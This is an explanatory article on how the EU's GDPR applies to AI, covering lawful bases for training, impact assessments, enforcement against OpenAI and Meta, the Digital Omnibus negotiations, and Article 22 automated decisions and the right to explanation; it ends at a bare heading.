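# The GDPR as AI regulation and as a model for AI law

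## What the GDPR is and when AI falls under it

The *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, is the European Union's general law on information about people. The European Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the member states sit, adopted it in April 2016, and it has applied since May 2018. It replaced a 1995 directive that each country had written into national law in its own way. A regulation, by contrast, binds directly and in the same wording throughout the EU. The GDPR covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Examples include names, identification numbers, location traces, online identifiers and an examiner's comments on a candidate's script. The person the data are about is called the data subject.

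Most of the duties fall on the controller, the company or public body that decides why and how to use the data. A controller with an office in the Union must follow the GDPR whenever it uses personal data in the context of that office's activities, even if the servers are elsewhere. A controller with no office there must follow it when it offers goods or services, including free ones, to people in the Union or monitors their behaviour there. Having a website that people in the Union can open is not enough to count as an offer. In the recitals, the numbered paragraphs that precede the articles, the European Union's legislators give examples of what does suggest an offer, such as letting people order in a local language or currency, or mentioning customers in the Union. A Californian company that sells chatbot subscriptions to people in Germany, in German and for euros, must therefore follow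 the GDPR.

Article 5 lists the principles. A controller must use personal data lawfully, which requires one of the six lawful bases in Article 6, such as consent. It must treat people fairly and be transparent about what it does with their data. It must collect data for specified purposes and not reuse them in ways incompatible with those purposes (purpose limitation), and hold no more than the purposes require (data minimisation). It must keep the data accurate and secure, and may not hold them in identifiable form for longer than it needs them. It must also be able to demonstrate all of this, so a firm that follows the other principles but keeps no evidence of it is still in breach.

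Every member state has at least one data protection authority, an independent regulator that may not take instructions from anyone. When a firm operates in several countries, the authority of the country where it has its main establishment takes the lead. The national authorities meet in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues common guidelines and can settle disputes between authorities with binding decisions. A data subject can complain to an authority, take the authority to court if it gives no news of the complaint within three months, or sue the controller directly and claim compensation.

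Under the GDPR, a breach of the principles or of people's rights can lead to a fine of up to 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide turnover in the preceding year, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the ceiling for firms with a turnover above 500 million euros. A lender with a turnover of 3 billion euros, for example, could be fined up to 120 million. If its turnover were 50 million, the ceiling would be 20 million, or 40% of a year's revenue. The limits are half as high for breaches of some other duties, including the duty to carry out an impact assessment, the written analysis of risks and safeguards that Article 35 requires before high-risk uses. An authority has to keep each fine proportionate and weigh factors such as gravity, intent and cooperation, so few firms are likely to face the maximum. It can also order a controller to stop using the data, which could harm an AI developer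 more than a fine.

### The argument that the GDPR already regulates AI

Nothing in the GDPR mentions artificial intelligence. Sartor (2020), in *The impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on artificial intelligence*, a study he wrote with Francesca Lagioia for the European Parliament, points out that the text has words for websites and social networks but none for machine learning or even big data, because its drafters had the internet in mind. The argument that it nevertheless regulates much of AI has three premises:

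1. Much of the AI that has serious consequences for people uses personal data, in training or in operation.
2. The GDPR's duties apply to any use of personal data, whatever the technology.
3. Authorities and courts enforce those duties.

If all three claims hold, the GDPR has regulated much of AI since 2018, without any need for an AI law. The claim about technology is the best supported. Under Recital 15, protection should be "technologically neutral", and the GDPR defines "processing" as any operation on personal data, from collection through storage and combination to erasure. The text also provides for enforcement, but only the record can show how authorities use their powers. The use of personal data varies between AI systems, as three examples show.

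Suppose first that Halden trains a credit-scoring model on its past loans, which is almost the same case that Sartor and Lagioia analyze. The training set holds each borrower's name, age, job, education and economic condition, and whether they defaulted, all of which is personal data. Training produces correlations between such features and the likelihood of default. In Sartor and Lagioia's view, these correlations are not personal data because they are not about anyone in particular. But some models leak parts of their training data, and lawyers dispute whether the point holds for every model. When a new applicant seeks a loan, her application and the risk score the model gives her are both personal data, even though she never supplied the score and it is only a probability.

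For a while it was unclear whether the score counted as personal data. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice held that an official's legal analysis of a residence permit application was not personal data, although the facts it used and its conclusion were. In Nowak, a later case about an exam candidate, the court treated the examiner's comments as personal data but would not let the candidate use data protection law to correct the examiner's judgement. The Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, took the broad view for automated profiling, under which people may see both the inputs and the inferences. Halden's applicant can therefore obtain her score. Getting it changed is harder, though she may provide more specific facts that support a different statistical conclusion, for example that she was a top student at a weak university. If the score alone decides her application, Article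 22, which covers solely automated decisions, also applies. The GDPR covers credit scoring both when the model is trained and when it is used.

The GDPR also covers a chatbot trained on web pages, though less obviously. Web pages contain people's names, careers, quarrels and illnesses, and this information is personal data even if it is already public. Copying the pages and training on them is processing. Most of the people described have never dealt with the developer, let alone consented, which makes it hard to say what the lawful basis is, but the GDPR applies regardless. Once the chatbot is running, its users type in details about themselves and others, and its answers may contain false statements about named people, which brings in the accuracy principle. Someone who uses it to write to her sister is exempt, because the GDPR excludes purely personal or household activity, but the company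 that provides the chatbot is not. It is less clear whether the GDPR covers a developer that has no office in the Union and offers nothing to people there. The GDPR applies only if the developer's scraping amounts to monitoring those people's behaviour. Recital 24 describes monitoring as tracking people on the internet, perhaps with profiling afterwards, and copying a page once arguably does not fit that description.

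A model that controls a turbine reads temperature, pressure, vibration and rotor speed, and adjusts valves. A 2018 EU regulation on non-personal data gives data on the maintenance needs of industrial machines as an example, and the turbine's readings are of the same kind. If the logs also record which operator was on shift, that part is personal data, but the model doesn't need it. A bad model could wreck the machine, black out a town or kill a technician, yet the GDPR would not govern its design. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI, can cover such a system because it regulates AI according to risk, whether or not the data concern people.

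The line between personal and non-personal data is not always clear, and it moves. Under recital 26, data are personal if someone is reasonably likely to be able to identify the person, given the cost, the time and the technology available. Anonymous data fall outside the GDPR, but data often turn out to be less anonymous than their publishers thought. Researchers found the health record of the governor of Massachusetts in a "de-identified" dataset by matching his date of birth, postcode and gender. Others matched anonymous Netflix ratings to signed reviews on a film site. Sartor and Lagioia conclude that whether an item is personal now depends on its context, that is, on what other data it can be combined with. The GDPR's reach therefore grows as AI gets better at making such matches.

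The definition has also become a political matter. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a November 2025 proposal to amend the GDPR and other digital laws, would narrow it. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October. That position keeps the existing wording, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Talks are waiting for the Parliament's position.

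### Harms that no individual claim captures

Some AI falls outside the GDPR because of who uses it. The regulation does not cover national security, and a separate directive covers police and prosecutors. A more interesting gap is that a system can use plenty of personal data, and be fully subject to the GDPR, yet cause harms that the GDPR does not protect against.

When a model is trained on patients' genetic data to predict disease, one patient's record hardly changes it. Unless somebody misuses her record, the patient can hardly say that the training injured her. But together the records let an employer or insurer pick out anyone with the same markers, which may include people who gave no data. An applicant has data rights when the insurer applies the model to him, but the group has none of its own. Sartor and Lagioia find no explicit endorsement of group privacy in the GDPR, although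 many scholars have called for it.

They see the same individualism in the test for legitimate interest, the lawful basis that allows a use of personal data without consent if it is necessary for a lawful aim that the person's interests do not override. The test weighs only the interests of the controller and the data subject. By their account, it could still rule out systems that read attitudes from faces or rate workers through pervasive surveillance, because there the harm to each person is large enough by itself. But it cannot add up small harms across a population or count harms to public debate. They also defend this limit, arguing that politically responsible bodies should decide whether a practice is good for society after wide debate, and that a company should not decide this in its own balancing exercise. That seems right, but it means that the GDPR leaves the decision to some other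 law, and they in fact call for binding rules on which applications to ban outright.

Procedural rules further limit enforcement by restricting collective claims, and few people will sue alone over a small loss. A data subject may mandate a non-profit body to complain or sue for her, and member states may let such bodies act without a mandate. But in 2018 the Court of Justice refused to let the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems bring other people's claims against Facebook in his home court along with his own.

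### The 2020 study for the European Parliament

If machine learning could not meet the GDPR's principles at all, the GDPR would be closer to a ban than to regulation. Some scholars had argued roughly this, saying that the EU would have to give up the GDPR or lose to the United States and China, whose firms could make full use of data. Sartor and Lagioia, both of the European University Institute in Florence, examined this claim in a June 2020 study requested by the European Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology. The study was background material for the Parliament's members and staff. Under its disclaimer, Sartor and Lagioia alone are responsible for its content, which does not represent the Parliament's position.

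They grant that large-scale machine learning is in tension with the GDPR, because it needs vast quantities of data about people for purposes that nobody had fully worked out when the data was collected. This most directly strains the principles of purpose limitation and data minimisation, but also the limits on storage, the special protection of sensitive data and the restrictions on automated decisions. Consent does not easily solve the problem, because it has to be specific and freely given, and people seldom understand the processing or have a real choice.

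They separate two uses that critics tend to conflate: learning general correlations from many people's records, and applying the resulting model to one person. For purpose limitation, the legal question is whether a new use is compatible with the original one, and the criteria include the distance between the purposes, people's expectations, the likely impact and the safeguards. Training hardly affects the individual, so they think distance and expectations should matter little there, provided that security is strong. Profiling does affect the individual, so the criteria apply strictly. Under Article 5, reuse for statistical purposes is also presumed to be compatible.

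Recital 162 limits that presumption to work whose results do not support decisions about any particular person, such as a study of market trends. Halden builds its model to make decisions about particular people, so a credit score would have to pass the ordinary compatibility test.

They read "necessary" in the minimisation principle as a matter of proportion, so a controller may use more data if the benefit outweighs the added risk. A controller can also sometimes minimise by weakening the link between data and person, for instance by replacing names with codes (pseudonymisation), while keeping the same number of records. They would treat any later re-identification as a new collection of personal data, unlawful unless it meets every condition for one. This is workable, but the coded records remain subject to the GDPR, since recital 26 counts them as personal data even before re-identification.

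From these readings they conclude that the GDPR needs no major change for AI, because its text allows authorities and courts to interpret it in a way that does not substantially hinder AI or put EU companies at a disadvantage. They also call it likely that the law will develop this way, but they made that forecast in 2020, before chatbots trained on much of the public web had reached a mass market. The premise that training barely affects the individual fits a loan model better than a system that may repeat personal information from its training data.

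The study criticises the GDPR for leaving so much open. It lists terms that controllers must interpret for themselves, including "compatible" purposes, "necessary" data, "meaningful" information about an automated decision and "appropriate" technical measures. Many of these require controllers to balance interests by making value judgements and forecasting risks, both of which are unreliable when the technology is new. The study acknowledges that open standards leave room to experiment where a strict rule would cover too much or too little. But the GDPR "offloads" the work onto controllers, who must manage risks "under the threat of heavy sanctions", as Kritikos (2020) puts it in *GDPR and AI*. Kritikos managed the project for the Parliament's research service.

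Sartor and Lagioia warn that uncertainty combined with stiff penalties may deter small companies from starting new ventures, rather than make them comply. They present this as a possibility, not a measured effect. It is plausible because a maximum fine of 20 million euros would burden Halden as a start-up far more than 4% of turnover would burden it as a large lender, and the start-up has fewer lawyers. Sartor and Lagioia propose guidance, especially from the EDPB and the national authorities, and a way for firms to ask in advance for a non-binding view on a planned system.

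## Lawful basis and impact assessments for AI

A developer needs a lawful basis before it collects any personal data. Most of the six bases in Article 6 are unavailable to a company that wants to train a language model on other people's web posts. It cannot get consent from millions of strangers, it has no contract with them, and no law requires it to train the model. Private firms that scrape the web for AI training therefore often rely on legitimate interest, as the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft from July, notes. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), final since 10 November, sets out three conditions for using this basis. A developer must meet all three and document its reasoning before it starts.

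### Legitimate interest, step by step

Suppose Marlow, a small developer, wants to train a model on 50 million public posts from a general discussion forum. It first needs a legitimate interest, which the EDPB says must be lawful, clearly articulated and "present and effective". Building an assistant that answers questions in Danish would qualify, but collecting posts in case they prove useful for a later product would not. A commercial interest can count if it is lawful, as the Court of Justice ruled in October 2024 in a case about a Dutch tennis association that had sold members' details to sponsors.

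Marlow must then show that it needs the data. It cannot use this basis if it could reasonably build an equally good assistant in a way that intrudes less on people. Training a language model requires a great deal of text, but not usernames, profile pages or phone numbers. The EDPB suggests that developers consider synthetic data, define precisely what they collect, filter out certain categories, and skip websites whose owners clearly oppose scraping. After collection, they can replace or pseudonymise what is left. The necessity requirement will seldom stop a project like Marlow's, though it should shrink the dataset.

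The last step is to weigh Marlow's interests against those of the people in the posts. A man who wrote about his divorce in 2011 expected other forum members to read it, and perhaps people using a search engine. He can hardly have expected a model to repeat the story to a stranger who types in his name. In Marlow's favour, his post is one of 50 million and will probably leave little trace in the model. Marlow can improve its position by removing names, leaving out sections where teenagers write, and announcing the training months ahead so that people can object. Early notice matters because removing someone's data from a finished model is much harder than leaving it out of the training set. The law does not set weights for these factors, so two careful lawyers could disagree about Marlow.

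Article 9 adds a further restriction for sensitive data. It prohibits the use of data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, and of data on health, sex life or sexual orientation, as well as genetic data and biometric data used to identify people. Its ten exceptions include explicit consent and data that the person has "manifestly made public", but not legitimate interest. If a woman writes on the forum under her own name that she has diabetes, Marlow can probably use the post. The exception for public data does not apply if her brother writes it about her, because she did not make the information public herself.

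The Court of Justice made this harder in July 2023, in a dispute between Meta and the German competition authority. It held that when a company collects a mixed set of data as a block, the prohibition applies if the set contains even one sensitive item and no exception applies. Any large collection of web text contains sensitive items. Read literally, the ruling would make most training of language models on web text unlawful in the EU, but so far authorities have not drawn that conclusion.

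### When the model itself is personal data

Once training ends, Marlow might delete the posts and argue that the GDPR no longer applies, since a model is only a large set of numbers. Veale, Binns and Edwards disputed this argument in *Algorithms that remember* (2018), citing two kinds of attack from security research. In model inversion, an attacker who has the model and knows a few things about a person recovers other facts about them from the training data. In membership inference, the attacker finds out whether a given person was in the training set, which is revealing if the set consists of, say, patients at a clinic. They argued that models open to such attacks resemble pseudonymised data, because someone with the right extra information can identify the individual. The law could then treat those models as personal data, and people could ask for access to them or for erasure.

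Authorities later disagreed about whether a large language model stores personal data. In a July 2024 discussion paper, the Hamburg authority argued that it does not, because training breaks text into fragments and keeps only the statistical relations between them. The Irish authority asked the EDPB for a common position, and the EDPB adopted Opinion 28/2024 that December.

In it the EDPB says that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant both that someone could extract training data about individuals directly from it and that someone could obtain such data through queries, on purpose or by accident. The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Marlow would have to show an authority how it chose its sources, how it limited memorisation and how the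 model held up against known attacks. If its records do not support its claim of anonymity, the authority can find it in breach of accountability even without extracting any personal data from the model. The test is sensible, but a model that passes today may fail when somebody publishes a better attack.

The EDPB also confirmed that legitimate interest can cover both developing and using a model, under the same three conditions. It gave developing a conversational assistant and detecting fraud as examples of possible interests. It did not analyse Article 9.

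What happens if the training was unlawful depends on who uses the model and what is left in it:

- If the model still contains personal data and its developer goes on to use it, the authority judges case by case whether the earlier breach makes the later use unlawful too.
- If a different company deploys that model, the company should have checked beforehand whether the developer trained it lawfully. How deep the check must go depends on the risk.
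- If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the model's operation, and the earlier breach does not taint it. The GDPR still covers whatever personal data users then type in.

An authority can fine the developer and also order it to erase the dataset or even the model. But the rule on anonymised models leaves a loophole of sorts, because a developer can train a model unlawfully, anonymise it, pay a fine for the training and keep the model.

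### Impact assessments

Article 35 always treats three uses of personal data as high-risk and requires an impact assessment for them: extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, large-scale use of sensitive data, and large-scale monitoring of public places. Halden's credit scoring falls under the first. National authorities publish lists of other uses that need an assessment, and in 2017 the EDPB's predecessor set out nine criteria, two of which are usually enough to require one. Marlow's project meets at least three, since it is large and uses new technology and sensitive data. The Commission now wants to replace the national lists with EU-wide ones.

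In the assessment, the controller must describe the processing and its purposes, judge whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, analyse the risks to people, and set out the measures planned to address them. Where appropriate, the controller should also ask the people affected or their representatives for their views. If a high risk remains despite these measures, the controller must consult the data protection authority before processing begins. The authority has eight weeks to give written advice, or fourteen in complex cases, and it can prohibit the processing. Controllers can avoid this consultation by concluding that their own measures have reduced the risk enough.

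Article 27 of the AI Act requires a separate assessment, which covers fundamental rights in general. Only some organisations that use high-risk systems must do one: public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI to score creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Halden would have to do one, but Marlow would not, because it only builds a general model. Halden would describe how long and how often it will use the system, which groups of people the system may affect, what harm they could suffer, who oversees it, and how people can complain. An insurer using the genetic markers described earlier would therefore have to consider people who never gave it any data. Organisations must also report the results to the market surveillance authority without being asked. The duty takes effect later than planned because a separate AI part of the Omnibus, in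 force since July 2026, postponed deadlines in the AI Act (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*).

Critics correctly object that under the GDPR firms assess themselves and need not publish the results. An authority can demand the assessment at any time and fine a company that has none, but that helps only if the authority asks, and outsiders cannot tell whether an assessment was thorough or perfunctory. Under the AI Act, public authorities will have to enter summaries of both assessments in an EU database, but this rule does not apply to private firms such as Halden.

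Large customers can assess an AI product more credibly than its developer can. In December 2024 SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutes, published its own assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot, found high risks and advised its members not to use the product for the time being. SURF had bargaining power and no reason to favour Microsoft. A developer has an interest in finding its own model safe, so its assessment is weak evidence of safety, though it gives an investigator a record of what the developer knew.

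### OpenAI in Italy and Meta in Cologne

On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, the Italian authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop using the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not informed people about the use of their data, had no apparent lawful basis for training, gave out inaccurate information about individuals and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The Garante then set conditions for lifting the order, including that OpenAI rely on consent or legitimate interest, rather than its contract with users, as the lawful basis for training. ChatGPT returned on 28 April with a fuller privacy notice, an age check and a form that let both users and non-users object to the use of their data for training.

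The penalty came much later, in December 2024, when the Garante announced a fine of 15 million euros, chiefly because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT without first settling on a lawful basis, had been opaque about it and had failed to report a data breach. It also ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and went to court, and in March 2026 the Rome court annulled it. In the meantime OpenAI had opened a European headquarters in Dublin, which made the Irish authority the lead regulator, and the Garante sent its file there. Although the fine was annulled, the earlier month-long restriction did change how ChatGPT treated people's data. The case supports the claim that authorities enforce the GDPR against AI, but enforcement here depended heavily on one national regulator acting before OpenAI had a European base.

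Meta announced that from 27 May 2025 it would train its AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU. A consumer organisation from North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent injunction, which the court refused on 23 May. The court applied the three-step test for legitimate interests. It accepted training AI as a legitimate aim. It found no milder means that would be equally effective, since training needs large amounts of data that Meta could not reliably anonymise in full. In balancing the interests, it gave weight to the fact that search engines could find the posts anyway, that Meta had left out direct identifiers such as names and email addresses, and that users could object or make their posts private.

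The court knew that the posts also concern third parties, who have no account in which to object, and that some posts contain sensitive data. On sensitive data, it relied on a 2019 judgment of the Court of Justice on search engines, under which the prohibition takes effect only once the person concerned asks for removal. That reading is generous to Meta, which chose its training data, whereas a search engine indexes whatever others publish. The ruling came in summary proceedings, so the court's view is provisional, and the Court of Justice has not yet decided the point. Even so, a developer in the EU can now cite both the ruling and the Irish authority's choice to let Meta go ahead.

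### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission wanted to turn this practice into law. The Omnibus would add an Article 88c to the GDPR that recognises developing and operating AI as a possible legitimate interest. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, controllers would still have to meet the necessity and balancing tests, and they would have to provide safeguards, including data minimisation, transparency and an unconditional right to object. The proposal would also allow some residual sensitive data in AI systems and reword Article 22 on automated decisions.

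The change to the definition of personal data would have a wider effect. Under the Commission's wording, information would not be personal for a company that cannot identify the person, even if someone else can. The Commission relied on a September 2025 judgment in which the Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data are not always personal for the recipient. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, opposed the change in their joint opinion of February 2026. White reports that the Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". They favoured Article 88c if it came with safeguards, according to Agence Europe (2026).

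The member states then changed position several times. They rejected the new definition in February. Their compromise of 15 April also removed Article 88c, which Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* took to be final. But a draft of 21 May again suggested that AI may rely on legitimate interest, as Tar and Newman (2026) reported in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says*. Denmark nevertheless regretted the loss of the article itself and saw little simplification left, as it wrote in the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text (P2B, GDPR, e-privacy/cookies, cyber)* (2026). In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) similarly complained that the reforms had largely moved into non-binding recitals and EDPB guidance. By September,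 a leaked draft again had a full article, now numbered 88bis. Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026) reports that the member states' ambassadors discussed a compromise on 7 October without adopting it and reached agreement on 21 October.

Accounts of the agreed text, Council document 14756/26, differ sharply. According to *AI* (2026), a 23 October statement from noyb, the campaign group Max Schrems founded, using personal data in the context of AI would "automatically be lawful" under the text. But as Cornelißen sets it out, Article 88bis permits the processing on the basis of a legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f), which includes a balancing test. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, also reports that Article 6 remains the legal basis. A company that invokes Article 88bis would therefore still have to show that the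 processing is necessary, and could still fail the balancing test. The Council would have had to declare the company's interest overriding to make AI use automatically lawful, and a reference to Article 6(1)(f) does not do that.

noyb is on firmer ground about the safeguards. The Council's text refers to the right to object in Article 21 and the organisational duties in Article 24, both of which apply anyway. The Commission had offered an unconditional right to object, whereas under Article 21 a person must give reasons relating to their own situation, and the company may carry on if it has compelling grounds. The man with the divorce post would have been better off under the Commission's version.

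The European teachers' unions raise a subtler worry about the September draft in ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026). They accept that the general test formally stays in place, but fear that singling out AI in the law creates a presumption in its favour. That could well happen. Article 88bis would nearly settle the first step of the test, and a judge with no fixed measure for weighing interests may give more weight to one that the legislature has named.

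The Council's text is stricter than the Cologne court on sensitive data. Such data may be in a training set only incidentally, and a company that finds them must delete them. If deletion is technically impossible, the company must keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties, according to Cornelißen. Marlow would gain a real exception to Article 9, which it lacks today, but would have to act without waiting for a complaint.

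The Council kept the definition of personal data, but this protects people less than the headlines suggested, because a new Article 25a brings back part of the Commission's idea. Under that article, pseudonymised data would not be personal for a third party that cannot identify the people behind them. If Marlow bought coded forum posts and could not identify the writers, it could train on them without the GDPR applying. The GDPR would apply again if Marlow passed the posts to a firm that can identify the writers.

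Reports also conflict on how Germany voted. noyb writes that the Council approved the text with Germany's support, while Rudl reports that Germany voted against it with Austria and Estonia. Rudl's account is more specific and fits the other evidence. Germany's known complaints concerned cookies, trade secrets and the lack of a prior study of the effects, not the AI article. noyb's *AI* (2026), an earlier statement from 21 September, links to a German proposal to loosen the rules for AI companies. Most likely Germany favoured the AI article but voted against the package that contained it.

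The plan has critics outside the institutions. In a survey of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish financial services, 64% opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without first obtaining consent (Kitson, 2026, *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*). Legitimate interest already allows this in many cases, so some respondents may have been objecting to current law.

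Rijo reports that members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. According to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026), the Parliament's camps were far apart in early October. Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027.

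## Automated decisions and the right to explanation

Even with a lawful basis for its data and a thorough impact assessment, Halden might not be free to let its model refuse loans without human involvement. Article 22 gives a person a right not to have a computer alone decide about her if the decision has legal effects on her or affects her in a similarly significant way. Unlike most of the GDPR, which concerns the data that go into a system, Article 22 concerns what a controller does with the output.

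### What Article 22 covers

The GDPR does not define "decision", but Recital 71 gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human involvement.

"Solely" causes more trouble, because a firm could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "confirm". The Article 29 Working Party said this is not enough in guidelines it revised in February 2018. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the result, and must consider all the relevant data. If one Halden officer signs off 400 of the model's verdicts in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each, and a court might well treat the decisions as solely automated. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took this view in April 2023 in a case about Uber, which had blocked drivers from its app on suspicion of fraud. Uber pointed to its review staff, but the court found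 their role little more than symbolic.

A decision has legal effects if, for example, it cancels a contract or denies someone a welfare benefit. Refusing credit, a job or a university place can be similarly significant. Targeted advertising usually is not, though the Working Party made an exception for cases such as repeatedly showing ads for high-interest loans to someone in financial difficulty.

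Article 22 allows solely automated decisions in three cases:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person. The Working Party read "necessary" narrowly, so a firm cannot use this exception if a less intrusive method would work as well. An employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job might qualify.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down safeguards. Recital 71 mentions the detection of fraud and tax evasion.
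- The person has given explicit consent. If Halden won't look at an application without it, the consent is hardly free.

Where a controller relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state her view and contest the decision. A controller may use sensitive data for such decisions only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it must have safeguards in both cases.

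Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 is a prohibition or a right that a person has to invoke. If it is a prohibition, Halden needs an exception before it switches the model on. Otherwise, Halden could automate every refusal and deal only with the applicants who object, and most would never object because they would not know that a computer had decided. The word "right" and the article's place in the chapter on data subjects' rights support reading it as a right to be invoked. But the exception for explicit consent would then make little sense, because a company would not need consent for something that is allowed until the person objects. The Working Party took Article 22 to be a prohibition, and the Court of Justice (CJEU) agreed when it first interpreted the article in December 2023.

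### When a credit score is the decision

That case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, which calculates the probability that a person will repay and sells this score to lenders. A lender turned down an applicant, known in the proceedings as OQ, after receiving a poor score. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, made the decision.

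The CJEU rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA produced the score by automated means, and the referring court in Wiesbaden had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The CJEU held that where a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, the score is itself the automated decision.

The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's action counted as a decision, OQ could ask the lender for the logic behind the score, but only SCHUFA would know that logic, and it would have no duty to disclose it. The ruling therefore puts the duties of Article 22 on the agency as well as the lender, as Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*.

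Calling the score a "decision" strains the word slightly, but otherwise firms could escape Article 22 by splitting one process between two companies. The weak point is the test of whether a lender "draws strongly" on the score. A lender that rejects 98% of low scorers clearly does, while one that rejects 60% after reading their bank statements may not, and the credit agency may not know which kind of lender it is dealing with. The law firm Michalsons notes that the EU court left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German exemption allows such scoring. The EU court did, however, express serious doubts about the German provision.

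### The dispute over explanations

SCHUFA settled who decides. It did not settle how much a person may learn about the decision, as the law firm Arthur Cox points out. Scholars had been arguing about that since 2016, on the basis of these passages:

- Articles 13 and 14 require a controller that takes solely automated decisions to announce this when it collects the data, or soon after if it gets them from someone else. It must also give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences.
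- Article 15 entitles a person to the same information on request, at any time.
- Article 22 lists human intervention, stating one's view and contesting the decision as minimum safeguards, but not explanation.
- Recital 71 repeats those safeguards and adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself.

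Goodman and Flaxman started the debate by arguing, in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016), that the GDPR effectively lets people demand an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. They thought an explanation should at least show how the input features relate to the prediction, for instance which ones count most.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) argued in *Why a right to explanation of automated decision-making does not exist* that under the GDPR people have only a "right to be informed" about how a system works in general, not a right to an explanation of a particular decision. A controller must give the information required by Articles 13 and 14 before it makes any decision, so that information can only be general. Article 15 uses the same words, and they interpreted them the same way. The European Parliament had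 wanted a right to explanation in the binding text of Article 22, but the legislators left it only in a recital.

Selbst and Powles replied in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017) that information is "meaningful" only if the person can use it, above all to contest the decision. They also challenged the distinction on technical grounds. Many models always give the same output for the same input, so someone who fully understands the system and knows her own data can work out why it made its decision. In *Why a right to legibility of automated decision-making exists in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017), Malgieri and Comandé likewise read Articles 15 and 22 together. They concluded that a person must be able to understand both how the system works and what it did in her case, and that a token human role does not remove that right.

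Edwards and Veale were more interested in whether a right to explanation would help than in whether it exists. In *Slave to the algorithm?* (2017) they warned of a "transparency fallacy". People already ignore privacy notices, they argued, and most will also lack the time and skill to use explanations. An applicant who learns why she was refused still can't tell whether the model treats women worse than men across all applications. They expected more from duties on the developer, such as impact assessments and certification, and from outside bodies with the power to inspect systems.

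### One refusal, explained three ways

Suppose a lender called Halden starts every applicant at 300 points. It adds 5 points for each €100 of monthly net income and 10 for each year in the current job. It subtracts 10 for each €100 of monthly debt repayments and 60 for each payment missed in the last two years. It lends to applicants who score at least 350. An applicant who earns €2,400 a month, has been in her job for two years, repays €600 a month and has missed one payment scores 300 + 120 + 20 − 60 − 60 = 320, so the system refuses her.

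A general description would list income and time in the job as factors that raise an applicant's score with Halden, debts and missed payments as factors that lower it, and 350 as the points she needs. Halden could send the same description to every applicant. An explanation of the decision in her case would give her the figures and points in this table.

| Factor | Her figure | Points | Change that alone would get her the loan | Change divided by typical spread |
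|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly net income | €2,400 | +120 | €600 more | 0.75 |
| Years in current job | 2 | +20 | 3 more | 1.0 |
| Monthly debt repayments | €600 | −60 | €300 less | 1.5 |
| Missed payments | 1 | −60 | 1 fewer | 2.0 |

The last two columns lead to a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in *Counterfactual explanations without opening the black box* (2017). It states the smallest change to a person's data that would have reversed the result. Since €600 and three years are not comparable, they divide each change by how much that factor typically varies between people, and add up the results:

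distance = Σ |change in factor *k*| / (median absolute deviation of factor *k*)

The median absolute deviation is the median distance of the values from their median. Here it is €800 for income, 3 years for time in the job, €200 for repayments and 0.5 for missed payments. Changing income alone gives a smaller distance than any other change or combination of changes. Halden would write, "If you had earned €3,000 a month, we would have approved the loan."

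That explanation is short, true and easy to understand, and it does not reveal the formula. But it can mislead by omission. If the missed payment is a bank's mistake, correcting it would lift her to 380 points, but a letter about her income gives her no reason to check. The smallest change is also not always the easiest, because she may be able to pay off a car loan sooner than she can get a 25% raise. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggested giving people several counterfactuals, which would solve most of these problems. A firm that needs to give only one can choose the one the applicant is least likely to dispute.

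### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

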